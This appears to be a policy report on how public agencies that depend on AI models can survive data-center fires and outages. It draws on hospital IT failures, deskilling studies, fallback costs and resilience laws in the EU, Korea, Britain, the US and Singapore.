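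Both rooms were back to normal temperatures by 5:20 p.m., but the systems took much longer to recover. Outpatient clinics began using computers again on July 27, and electronic prescribing returned on July 29. Most of the remaining functions took until the end of August, about six weeks after the failure. Few people understood how the old systems fitted together, and replacement storage took about four weeks to arrive. In 2020, the trust had worked out an order for restoring its systems, but it had stored the list on one of the damaged disks.

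Staff ran what the trust called a "Paper Hospital", writing prescriptions, test requests and discharge summaries by hand, which many had never done before. A new group of junior doctors arrived on August 3, in the middle of the outage, and had to learn the hospital and the paper system at the same time. The trust had asked office staff to work from home because of the heat, so fewer people were available to help. The trust later concluded that it needed more printed forms and instructions that were easier to find.

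The hospitals kept working at a reduced rate. In the two weeks to July 31, they handled 84% of the usual number of outpatient appointments for July, 71% of planned surgical admissions, 68% of diagnostic tests and 64% of referrals. The trust also relied on other hospitals whose computers still worked, sending them some of its riskiest emergencies, including heart and transplant patients, because their records were still available.

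By January 2023 the trust had found no deaths or severe harm linked to the outage. In the worst recorded case, a pancreas transplant could not go ahead because staff could not get blood results quickly enough to monitor the patient safely afterward. Nobody else received that pancreas, but the patient later had a successful transplant. Staff reported 20 cases of low harm, such as a missed medicine or a delayed scan follow-up, and 145 incidents with no harm. The trust reviewed itself, but an outside medical director chaired the inquiry into harm. Staff reported fewer incidents than usual while the systems were down, so some minor harm probably went unrecorded.

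Doctors had to treat patients without their medical histories. One senior clinician described crying many nights because they worried they had missed something. On August 5, seventeen days into the outage, the trust's leaders wrote to staff, promising to support decisions staff had made using their professional judgment. Such a letter is easy to prepare in advance and is most useful on the first day. The trust recommended a procedure for decisions that staff must make with incomplete information. A benefits office needs one too, because a caseworker who fears blame for an overpayment will leave the claim undecided.

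The trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology, and a supplier provided free storage worth about £1 million. The total cost was certainly higher, since the £1.4 million excludes the postponed operations, the extra hours and the additional day of leave the trust gave every employee.

Paper worked fairly well at Guy's and St Thomas' partly because the computers had mostly stored information and passed it on. The doctors had lost their records, but they could still examine a patient and reach a diagnosis. When an office loses an AI that has read and judged its claims for five years, its staff may no longer have the skill to do that work themselves.

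### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which was active only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without the AI.

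The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

This kind of comparison can't separate the AI's effect from everything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor looked. The two centers with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as often happens by chance when an unusually good period ends.

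With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without any AI a few months earlier. If the tool helps and only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. The patients or the workload had probably changed too, although doctors who had stopped searching carefully might also have missed growths that the AI failed to mark.

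In a reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) questioned the word "deskilling". They argued that doctors with a reliable tool shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as deciding which growths matter, and that this is dangerous only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. The Polish team answered that its study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should come next.

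A later Norwegian trial suggests otherwise. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after the AI period was about the same as before it.

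The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether before the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. An outage is more like the Polish situation, because staff would have been using the AI until it failed. Even a temporary loss of skill would therefore affect them when they had to work without it.

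Other research on colonoscopy is mostly encouraging. A Japanese study followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their performance when they worked without AI, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. But doctors also improve with three more years of experience, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations than those who had trained without it, but the study had only six doctors. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

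The problem is different for caseworkers hired after the AI arrived, who have no earlier skill to lose. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for ultrasound staff, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never become able to notice its mistakes, though it acknowledges that nobody has directly shown a loss of skill in that field.

Researchers have studied this question for longer in aviation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position or recognizing a failed instrument. When they navigated without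 the flight computer, they strayed from 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.

Physical skills can fade too. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a test. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

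These results are reasonably sound, though the samples are small and benefits work differs from flying. Judging a claim is more like navigating than steering, because the caseworker has to remember rules and notice what doesn't fit. If this similarity holds, an agency should expect caseworkers to need regular practice at judging claims, even if they once did it all day. Twenty years of experience, mostly from before the AI, would be weak evidence that a caseworker can still do it.

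### When another machine is the better fallback

Keeping enough people to do all the work by hand is extremely expensive. Suppose the 2,500 cases a day that the office can clear without AI come from 100 caseworkers at 25 cases each. Clearing all 10,000 by hand would take 400 caseworkers. At €50,000 a year each, the extra 300 cost €15 million a year. If the AI fails for five days once in ten years, the agency pays:

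€150 million ÷ 37,500 cases = €4,000 for each case that it keeps out of the backlog

Paying those tenants' rent for several months would be cheaper. The extra staff could do other useful work between outages, which lowers the real cost, but the agency would have to stop that work when it needs them. A second automated system, such as a tested substitute model at another site, could probably handle the same workload for much less.

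People are also a poor fallback for work they could never do fast enough. Korea's flood warning network, for example, needs a second computer system as its first backup, with people covering the most dangerous places if both systems fail. People are a poor fallback, too, where they would have to take over within seconds. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a faulty speed reading caused the autopilot to hand control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites the accident report, which listed the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the contributing causes. The article adds that lost skill does the most damage when someone has to act quickly and decisively.

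The case for having people do the work is strongest when a decision can wait an hour or a day, seriously affects one person, and depends on facts that don't fit a form. Examples include refusing a housing claim and phoning an old person who lives alone and has not answered for two days. People can also still make decisions when a software bug disables both the main model and its substitute, as long as they can reach the records.

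Most services involve both kinds of work. In the housing agency, a second model can sort the ten thousand documents while caseworkers decide the urgent claims and check every refusal. The agency then needs perhaps 100 people who can work unaided, instead of 400, and it should base that number on how many urgent cases arrive on a bad day.

### Four kinds of fallback

An agency can combine several fallbacks, because they fail in different circumstances.

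| Fallback | Best for | Cost before an outage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff regularly do some cases unaided | Urgent and difficult cases | Some of the staff's time every day | Too slow for the full load |
| Simple software with fixed rules | Routine cases | Updates whenever the law changes | Can't read photographs or free text |
| Paper | Urgent cases when all computers are down | Forms, printed lists and rehearsals | Staff must type everything in later |
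| Paused deadlines and provisional payments | Protecting citizens while they wait | Very little | Doesn't shorten the backlog |

Suppose the office keeps its caseworkers in practice by setting aside 2% of its cases, or 200 a day, for them to do without the AI. At 25 cases each, this takes eight caseworkers, six more than the same cases would take with the AI. If all 100 caseworkers take turns, each works without the AI one day every two and a half weeks. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberate practice, with separate checks on how well staff perform with and without the AI. The agency can also use these checks to see where its caseworkers and the AI disagree.

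Nobody knows whether 2% is enough. In the Polish study, the doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Either the fall had other causes, or even that much unaided work did not preserve the skill. The agency should measure its staff's unaided speed and error rate, and increase the share of unaided work if either gets worse.

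Staff may avoid practising without the AI if it makes them look bad. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports comments from a survey of 23 airlines that pilots sometimes don't fly by hand because they fear flight monitoring will flag their deviations. A caseworker with a target of 100 cases a day has the same reason to leave the AI on. The agency can avoid this by setting a lower target for days without the AI.

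Rule-based software is older and duller than a language model and runs on an ordinary server. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 daily cases are renewals in which the tenant reports no change. A short program can extend these for a month without reading any documents. With caseworkers still clearing 2,500 others by hand, the five-day backlog shrinks:

5 × (10,000 − 4,000 − 2,500) = 17,500 cases

The office clears that in 17.5 working days instead of 37.5. Some tenants whose income has risen will receive too much for a month. The program also needs a copy of the claims data at its own site, or a fire that stops the AI will stop the program too.

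Paper is the only one of these that works when every computer is down, but it needs preparation. Staff should have printed forms, telephone numbers and a recent list of people due a payment, which should be locked away because it contains personal data. They also need time afterward to enter what they wrote into the system. At five minutes a case, entering 12,500 decisions takes just over 1,000 hours, which is more than a full working day for all 100 caseworkers. Guy's and St Thomas' was still matching paper notes to electronic records when it published its review six months after the heatwave.

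Pausing deadlines clears no cases, but it decides who pays for the delay. A tenant who can't upload a payslip should not lose a claim because the last day to do so fell during the outage, and existing payments should continue until somebody can review them. New applicants with urgent needs may require money before caseworkers can reach the records. If the agency provisionally pays €900 to 5,000 urgent applicants over the five days, and 5% turn out not to qualify, it risks losing:

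5,000 × 0.05 × €900 = €225,000

That is a small fraction of the €15 million a year for idle staff. Before an outage, the agency has to get the legal power to make such payments and specify what triggers them, so that officials don't lose time debating whether they can pay. The pause should apply only to the citizen's deadlines. If the agency's own deadline for deciding claims is paused too, the outage still harms the tenant, who waits longer for a decision.

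## What current rules require

A second site costs money every year, while the disaster it guards against may never happen, so many agencies will pay for one only if a rule makes them. The EU, Korea, Britain, the United States and Singapore all have rules on disaster planning. The rules differ in whom they bind, whether the plan must cover the loss of a whole site, how quickly the service must return, whether anyone must test the plan in practice, and whether AI is included. The most demanding rules apply to financial firms in the EU and to the US government's most sensitive systems. Most other public bodies can comply with every rule without knowing whether an AI model they rent would be available after a fire.

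### Who has to comply

The EU divided the subject between two directives in 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with physical threats such as accidents, natural disasters and sabotage. Member states had until July 17, 2026 to identify the organizations it covers in eleven sectors, including health, water and central government. These organizations must assess their risks and take measures to prevent, withstand and recover from incidents. Digital infrastructure is one of the eleven sectors, but Article 8 exempts it from those duties, so the EU's main law on physical threats imposes no requirements on a data center company like OVHcloud.

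Such companies fall under the other directive, NIS2. It is a cybersecurity law, but Article 21 requires an "all-hazards approach" that includes the computers' physical surroundings. NIS2 also covers central government bodies, but each country decides whether to include local ones. A city's housing office may therefore have duties under NIS2 in one country but not in another. Banks, insurers and other financial firms follow a separate regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

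Korea's parliament amended its laws two months after the Pangyo fire, with companies like Kakao in mind. The duty to have a disaster plan now covers online services with at least 10 million daily users or 2% of the country's internet traffic, and data center companies with at least 22,500 square meters of computer rooms or 40 megawatts of power. The science ministry's follow-up rules restrict what can share a room with lithium batteries, including power cables like the one that burned in Pangyo. These rules did not apply to the government's own data centers, because the amended laws regulate businesses. Almost three years later, the Daejeon center still had lithium batteries in a server room. Public systems had no recovery deadlines of their own until the A1 to A4 grades of 2026.

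Singapore's parliament passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. About two thirds of the country's 70 data centers are large enough to fall under it, according to Lee's *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026). The main license covers data centers with at least 10 megawatts for computing equipment and cloud companies that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. The responsible ministry MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) explains that centers an operator uses only for itself are not covered. A government center that serves only its owner would therefore not have to meet the resilience duties. The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) also exempts centers in the government's own buildings from a second license, which mainly concerns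 energy use.

Britain declared data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024. That status brings support from government and the security agencies in an emergency, but it imposes no legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to impose them. The government introduced it on November 12, 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). As introduced, the bill covers data centers of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts if the owner is the only user. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on November 24, 2026. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation.

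As introduced, the British bill did not make government departments regulated operators. Ministers promised to hold them to similar standards through a separate action plan. Hospital trusts have had legal duties since 2018 under the regulations that the bill amends, but Guy's and St Thomas' still lost both its data centers in one afternoon.

In the United States, a law called FISMA requires federal agencies to secure their own systems and those that contractors run for them, and the standards agency NIST writes the requirements. Cloud companies that sell to agencies go through FedRAMP, a program that checks them against NIST's list of security controls. FISMA does not cover the states' own systems, although states run many of the benefit programs that people depend on.

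Governments have some reason to exempt themselves from such laws. A ministry can give its agencies orders without licensing them, and fining a public body only moves public money around. But an order inside a government is easier to postpone. In Daejeon, one agency was still waiting for its standby when the fire broke out, and there was no outside regulator to object to the delay.

### Losing a whole site, and for how long

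American agencies rate each system low, moderate or high according to the harm its failure would do. For systems rated moderate or high, NIST's controls require a second site to store the data and a second site to run the system, far enough from the primary sites to avoid the same threats. Systems rated low need only a contingency plan and backups.

In October 2024, the EU issued detailed requirements under NIS2 for cloud and data center companies. These companies must keep backups off the main system's network and far enough away to escape a disaster at the main site. Bati Courtage thought it had bought this kind of backup from OVHcloud. However, the requirement concerns how a provider keeps its own services running, so it might not govern where the provider stores a cheap backup that it sells to a customer.

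DORA's technical standards are the most specific. They require a financial firm's recovery plans to consider the total failure of a data center, natural disasters, physical attacks, widespread power cuts, and political instability in the country where a supplier stores the data. The EU adopted this list in 2024, two years before the drone strikes in the Gulf.

Korea's amended law lists dispersing and duplicating servers, storage, networks and power supplies among the subjects of a disaster plan. Kakao had done some of this before the fire, so the law's effect depends largely on how closely the ministry examines the plans. In Singapore, clause 15 of the bill requires continuity and recovery plans "as may be prescribed", which leaves their content to later regulations and codes of practice. The authorities were still working these out in October 2026.

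Few of the rules set a recovery time. DORA and NIST leave the figure to the organization. The exception is clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. DORA's standards allow them no more than two hours to recover critical functions. Singapore's telecom and media regulator, IMDA, asks operators in its voluntary *Advisory Guidelines for Resilience and Security of Data Centres* (2025) to work out how long an outage their customers could tolerate.

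Letting operators set their own deadlines makes sense where they know more about the service than the regulator does, but it also lets an agency comply by choosing a deadline of three weeks. Korea avoids this for public systems because each system's grade determines its deadline and a review committee checks the grade. Other countries could use the same method with different deadlines.

### Which tests the rules ask for

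Financial firms in the EU must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and the tests must include a switch from the main systems to the standby. Under NIS2, cloud and data center companies must run tests at planned intervals, but they can choose the interval.

NIST's 2010 contingency guide, SP 800-34, recommends different exercises depending on a system's rating. For a low-rated system, staff can talk through the plan. For a moderate-rated system, they practice parts of the recovery, such as restoring data from a backup. The guide recommends moving the work to a second site only for a high-rated system. A housing claims system would probably rate moderate, so an American agency could pay for a second site for years without running the service from it, while still following the guide.

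The most relevant test for a cloud customer is in Singapore's guidelines for cloud companies, also from February 2025. IMDA asks the companies to test failover for every availability zone in their Singapore region, and for the global services on which customers in Singapore depend. Testing the global services matters because a zone can be working while a login or management service on another continent is down. But companies may run the test on a representative copy of their systems with the same settings, which shows whether the settings work but may not reveal that the real standby needs a tool that would be lost in the same fire as the main system.

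None of these tests fully simulates the loss of a site, because none expressly forbids staff from using the first site's tools. A bank could pass its yearly switchover test under DORA with the same fault that Kakao had.

### A fire the day after an inspection

Inspections are cheaper than exercises and can't cause an outage, so authorities often turn to them after a disaster. Following the Daejeon fire, the city and its fire service checked five large local data centers on September 30 and October 1, 2025. One of them, which belonged to the Lotte group's IT company, Lotte Innovate, caught fire at 4:59 a.m. on October 2, as Shin and Son reported in *Fire breaks out at Lotte Innovate Data Center in Daejeon*. Firefighters put it out in 39 minutes. Officials suspected a battery in a UPS in the first-floor computer room but had not yet established the cause.

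Inspections still have some use despite this fire, because inspectors can check that alarms and extinguishers work, and these may well have kept the fire small. A fault inside a battery cell is much harder to see, and the inspectors had only two days for five buildings. The Pangyo center and the battery that burned in the government's Daejeon center had also passed their inspections.

The fire service planned to inspect the government's Daejeon center five months before the fire, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The fire agency told parliament that Daejeon was the only one of the government's centers it had not inspected the year before, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Daejeon Center Unable to Conduct Fire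 Safety Inspection*. Secrecy also hindered the response. The agency's acting chief said building plans had been hard to obtain during the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025). The agency has since begun checking whether public and private centers separate batteries from servers.

Even a thorough inspection that spring might not have prevented the fire. State auditors concluded in September 2026 that two unlicensed subcontractors had replaced the batteries without turning off the power to the battery rack. An inspector could have objected to batteries in a server room, but could not have caught the subcontractors' mistake because their work had not started.

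A rough calculation shows how much downtime each precaution prevents. Suppose a center has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fire that stops its services for 95 days, inspections prevent half of these fires, and a working standby takes over within a day.

| Precaution | Days lost per year on average | The same in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 × 95 = 0.095 | 137 |
| Inspections | 0.0005 × 95 = 0.0475 | 68 |
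| A standby that always works | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 1.4 |
| A standby that works half the time | 0.001 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 95) = 0.048 | 69 |

A reliable standby protects the service far better than inspections do, but one that works only half the time protects it about as well as inspections and costs much more. If a rule requires a standby without a realistic test, the agency may be buying an unreliable one. Inspections are still necessary because a standby doesn't protect people inside a burning building.

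### Where AI comes in

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with how an AI system should cope with faults. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Because the wording makes both redundancy and backup plans optional, a developer could reasonably argue that well-tested software at a single site complies. The article does not mention data centers, second sites or recovery times.

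High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and prioritizing emergency calls. The duties for these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

Even then, the housing agency's model may be exempt. The act exempts AI that performs a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example. A program that reads payslips and marks claims complete or incomplete could fit that description, as long as it doesn't build a profile of the tenant. The exemption is sensible if the concern is unfair decisions, because a sorting program decides little. But it is a poor fit for the risk of an outage, which can stop an office by leaving ten thousand claims a day unsorted.

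The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI in US federal agencies, including testing before use, human oversight and a fail-safe that limits serious harm. The fail-safe might be a message telling citizens to telephone, so an agency could comply without a second site to run the model. Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also requires risk management and human oversight for high-impact uses.

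On October 19, 2026, Britain's government proposed an amendment on AI to a government bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen and to stop them from recurring. Later regulations will supply the details. The amendment addresses attacks and faults involving AI, so it may not cover a model that is unavailable because the building housing it has flooded.

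The general rules usually treat AI as ordinary software, which protects its users better than it may seem. For example, a model that a bank rents is an IT service under DORA, so the bank has to include it in its recovery plans and tests.

| Rules | Who is bound | Loss of a whole site | Recovery time | Live test | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Critical Entities Directive | Critical organizations, but not data centers | Part of the risk assessment | None | Exercises of any kind | No special rules |
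| EU: NIS2 | Cloud and data center companies, central government | Distant backups, for the companies | Operator chooses | At intervals the operator chooses | As ordinary software |
| EU: DORA | Financial firms | Yes | Firm chooses; two hours for clearing houses | Yearly, with a switch to the standby | As an IT service |
| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI | Not mentioned | None | None for site loss | Yes, but a backup is optional |
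| Korea: laws after Pangyo | Large private services and data centers | Dispersal and duplication | None | No set site-loss test | No special rules |
| UK: bill as introduced | Data centers, cloud and IT service companies, some essential services | No specific duty | None | No set site-loss test | Amendment on AI incidents |
| US: NIST and FedRAMP | Federal agencies and their cloud suppliers | Yes, for moderate and high systems | Agency chooses | Failover for high systems | As ordinary software |
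| Singapore: law and guidelines | Large cloud and data center companies | Recovery plans, details pending | None yet | Failover tests, voluntary | No special rules |

### A model rented from a company that rents

Suppose the housing agency rents its payslip reader from a small AI company, which runs the model on accelerators rented from a cloud company. The cloud company leases space in somebody else's building, and that building burns down.

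The landlord is responsible for power, cooling and fire safety. The cloud company has carried out its recovery plan once customers can start servers again in another region, but it has to provide spare accelerators there only if the AI company has reserved them. The AI company's own plan may be just to rent new accelerators when they become available, and the agency's plan may be just to call the AI company.

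All of them may even have deadlines and meet them. Say the cloud company allows itself 24 hours, the AI company 24 hours from the moment it has servers, and the agency 8 hours to reconnect the model and check it:

24 + 24 + 8 = 56 hours

If the agency has promised tenants a working service within a day, it misses the target by 32 hours, although nobody in the chain has broken a rule.

The legal texts leave this gap in different places. NIS2 requires an organization to consider the security of its direct suppliers, and the agency's only direct supplier here is the AI company. In its original form, the British bill lets regulators designate a supplier as critical only if it directly supplies an operator the law already regulates, so a company that sells only to government departments would not qualify by that route. The AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models require protection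 of the physical infrastructure, but as part of cybersecurity. The rules are meant to keep thieves and attackers away from the model and do not guarantee that it will be available to customers.

In Singapore, whether the law covers an AI company depends on how the company packages its product. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) explains that the law covers companies that rent out computing infrastructure or a platform for building software, but not those that sell finished software as an online service. A finished payslip reader is probably software, while access to a bare model, on which the agency builds its own reader, looks more like a platform. The law could therefore cover one product and not the other, even if both use the same model on the same accelerators. A small company would fall below the revenue threshold in either case.

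A bank has stronger rights under DORA. Its contract must name the regions or countries where the supplier processes and stores the data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also test its own contingency plans, and the bank must consider the supplier's subcontractors. In November 2025, EU financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers that they will oversee directly, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models. The supervisors can fine a supplier that withholds information, but they can only make recommendations about resilience.

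The American controls for high-impact systems also require planning for enough computing capacity during an emergency. This addresses the missing accelerators more directly than any of the European rules, but it doesn't apply to moderate-impact systems, which would probably include a claims service. A housing agency can still negotiate the same terms as a bank, but it has to identify those terms itself and persuade a supplier that has no legal reason to agree.

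### Why regulators have not gone further

Singapore's regulators have explained their limits most fully. They intend to hold a data center operator responsible only for what it directly controls, so a company that rents out space will have no duties for its tenants' equipment. That is fair, because the company can't test its tenants' software. But if each company is responsible only for its own part, someone else has to make sure the parts recover together. Yip Hon Weng, a member of parliament, proposed testing shared recovery where providers depend on the same critical systems, according to CNA's *Yip Hon Weng on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026).

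Regulators also worry about driving investment away. Lee reported that two members of parliament asked during the debate whether the requirements could send data centers to rival countries. The ministry promised to accept existing industry certificates where it can and to give older centers time to adapt. It prefers codes of practice to detailed law because it can update them as technology changes. This is a good reason to keep details such as battery voltage out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out a duty to test recovery, which would have been as useful in 2010 as it is now.

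Suppliers argue for precise rules. BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed Singapore's decision to leave out finished software and asked for consultation before any change. It wrote that well-defined duties are easier for companies to meet and for governments to enforce. It also feared that other countries would copy a loosely worded law. Its members would save money under a narrow law, but the argument has some merit. A rule for all online software would put the same burden on a tool that summarizes meetings as on one that finds an emergency caller's address. A rule based on what the public service needs, like the inherited grades, would avoid that problem without exempting all finished software.

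The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. Britain's House of Commons voted 255 to 77 in June 2026 against requiring a strategy on the risks of foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Such a strategy might have shown which services depend on the same few suppliers, but it would not have created any backup sites.

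Cost is behind most of these reasons, and the companies that would pay for more protection are often not the ones that suffer from an outage. When cooling failed at a Singapore data center in October 2023, 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions by customers of major banks failed, according to MDDI. Governments bear much of the loss themselves but may not count it. The Daejeon center first estimated its fire damage at 59.7 billion won, and state auditors later put it at 351.1 billion, The Korea Times reported. The higher figure exceeds the 306 billion won that the government planned to spend on protecting its first 134 systems. That protection would not have saved the burned machines, and the next such fire may be decades away. But an official who weighed the cost of a standby against the center's own estimate would have undervalued the standby almost sixfold.

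## Which conditions should be met before a service depends on AI

Current rules leave most public agencies free to decide how much protection an AI service needs. An agency could therefore launch the service first and pay for a second site once the AI has proved useful. The argument for arranging the protection earlier has five premises:

1. Losing the service does serious harm.
2. AI is in the service's critical path.
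3. The AI runs in few facilities.
4. Fires, attacks and other disasters sometimes destroy or disable such facilities.
5. Protection costs less before the service depends on AI than afterward, and agencies are more likely to buy it then.

If all five premises are true of a service, its agency should meet certain conditions before letting the service depend on AI. But there is a serious objection to each premise, and for many services at least one is false.

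### Harm and dependence

Staff at Guy's and St Thomas' and Korean immigration officers coped with outages, which an official could cite as evidence that people manage better than planners expect. But the doctors could still make a diagnosis, and the immigration officers had to manage for only three days. A tenant can perhaps wait two weeks for housing support, while a caller who is having a heart attack and can't give an address may have only minutes. The premise about harm is true of only a minority of services, so an agency would waste money by protecting them all equally.

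Conditions are worth setting even though most government AI is still an assistant, because staff cuts can make an assistant essential. An agency can check whether this has happened by switching the AI off for one working day a year and counting how many urgent cases its staff finish. If 1,000 urgent claims arrive and staff decide 990, the AI is still an assistant for urgent claims. If they decide 400, the service depends on the AI, even if it is officially described as an assistant. An agency that considers the test too dangerous to run already depends on the AI.

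### How few facilities there are

AI safety researchers have written about concentration mostly among companies and models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned from independent experts, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67% of the world's cloud computing. In the following edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a small number of models now support applications in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread across all these sectors. They add that models from different developers may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways. Shared weaknesses would make a substitute model less effective as a protection against software faults, but would not reduce its protection against a fire.

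Vipra and Korinek (2023) warn in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that a few companies with monopoly profits could develop powerful models faster, and that a model that does more kinds of work has more ways to malfunction. A second data center would not reduce these risks, because they come from what the models might do rather than from physical failure.

Market shares are weak evidence that AI runs in few buildings. A cloud company with a third of the market may have hundreds of data centers, and it can afford better engineers than a ministry can. But a public service can use only the buildings that its contract, security clearance and data rules allow, and for some Korean agencies that currently means one building in Daegu. Each agency therefore has to count the buildings it can use.

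Few organizations have done this kind of work. The 2025 edition found little research on predicting or limiting single points of failure in AI, and no established way to model how one failure spreads through society. It warns that the measures it discusses, such as technical standards and audits, are costly and complex. They aim mainly to make each model more reliable, but even a perfectly reliable model stops if the data center running it burns down. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, surveyed data center operators for Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. They found 83% of operators cover their own operations in risk assessments, but only 39% cover the wider risks from the suppliers they depend on.

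### How often data centers fail

The Energy Incident Register is a public list of accidents at energy sites and data centers. It lists 8 data center fires and power failures worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by October, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). The trade publication Data Center Dynamics ran the story as *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*.

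The rise from 8 in 2024 to 20 in 2025 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the true rate had been the same in both years, a gap that wide would occur only about 4% of the time. New data centers can't explain the rise either, because the total number did not grow two and a half times in a year.

Better reporting probably explains a good deal. The register first listed 93 incidents since 2010, of which 47 dated from 2024 or later. By the time ServerNews published its article in mid-October, the total had grown to 174, but only 50 of those dated from 2024 or later. The editors had added 78 older incidents and just three recent ones, which makes the rise look much smaller:

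| Version of the register | Incidents a year, 2010–2023 | Incidents a year, 2024–October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 93 incidents | 3.3 | 17 | Fivefold |
| Later, 174 incidents | 8.9 | 18 | Twofold |

The records for older years are probably still incomplete, since a small fire in 2012 is harder to find than one last month. New buildings could plausibly account for the remaining doubling. The Energy Incident Register is also growing quickly across all kinds of energy sites. *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026), published on November 21, is entry 2989, and *Car crashes into substation at Cradley Heath traffic island* (2026), published thirteen days later, is entry 3205. The register's editors publish some entries from first reports and recheck them as more sources appear, so the recent figures may change too.

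Other counts are lower because they include only larger events. *Data centre fires*, from the insurance broker Lockton, lists at least 22 significant fires or explosions between 2014 and 2023, or about two a year. An older article in DCD found an average of 1.5 major fires a year, with 17.5 hours of downtime each. That average leaves out an incident that destroyed two data centers, the kind of event a standby is for. According to the article, the industry also keeps many fires secret. After the Pangyo fire, Uptime Institute identified 14 high-profile outages since 2020 that involved fires or fire suppression systems. It found no increase relative to the number of data centers.

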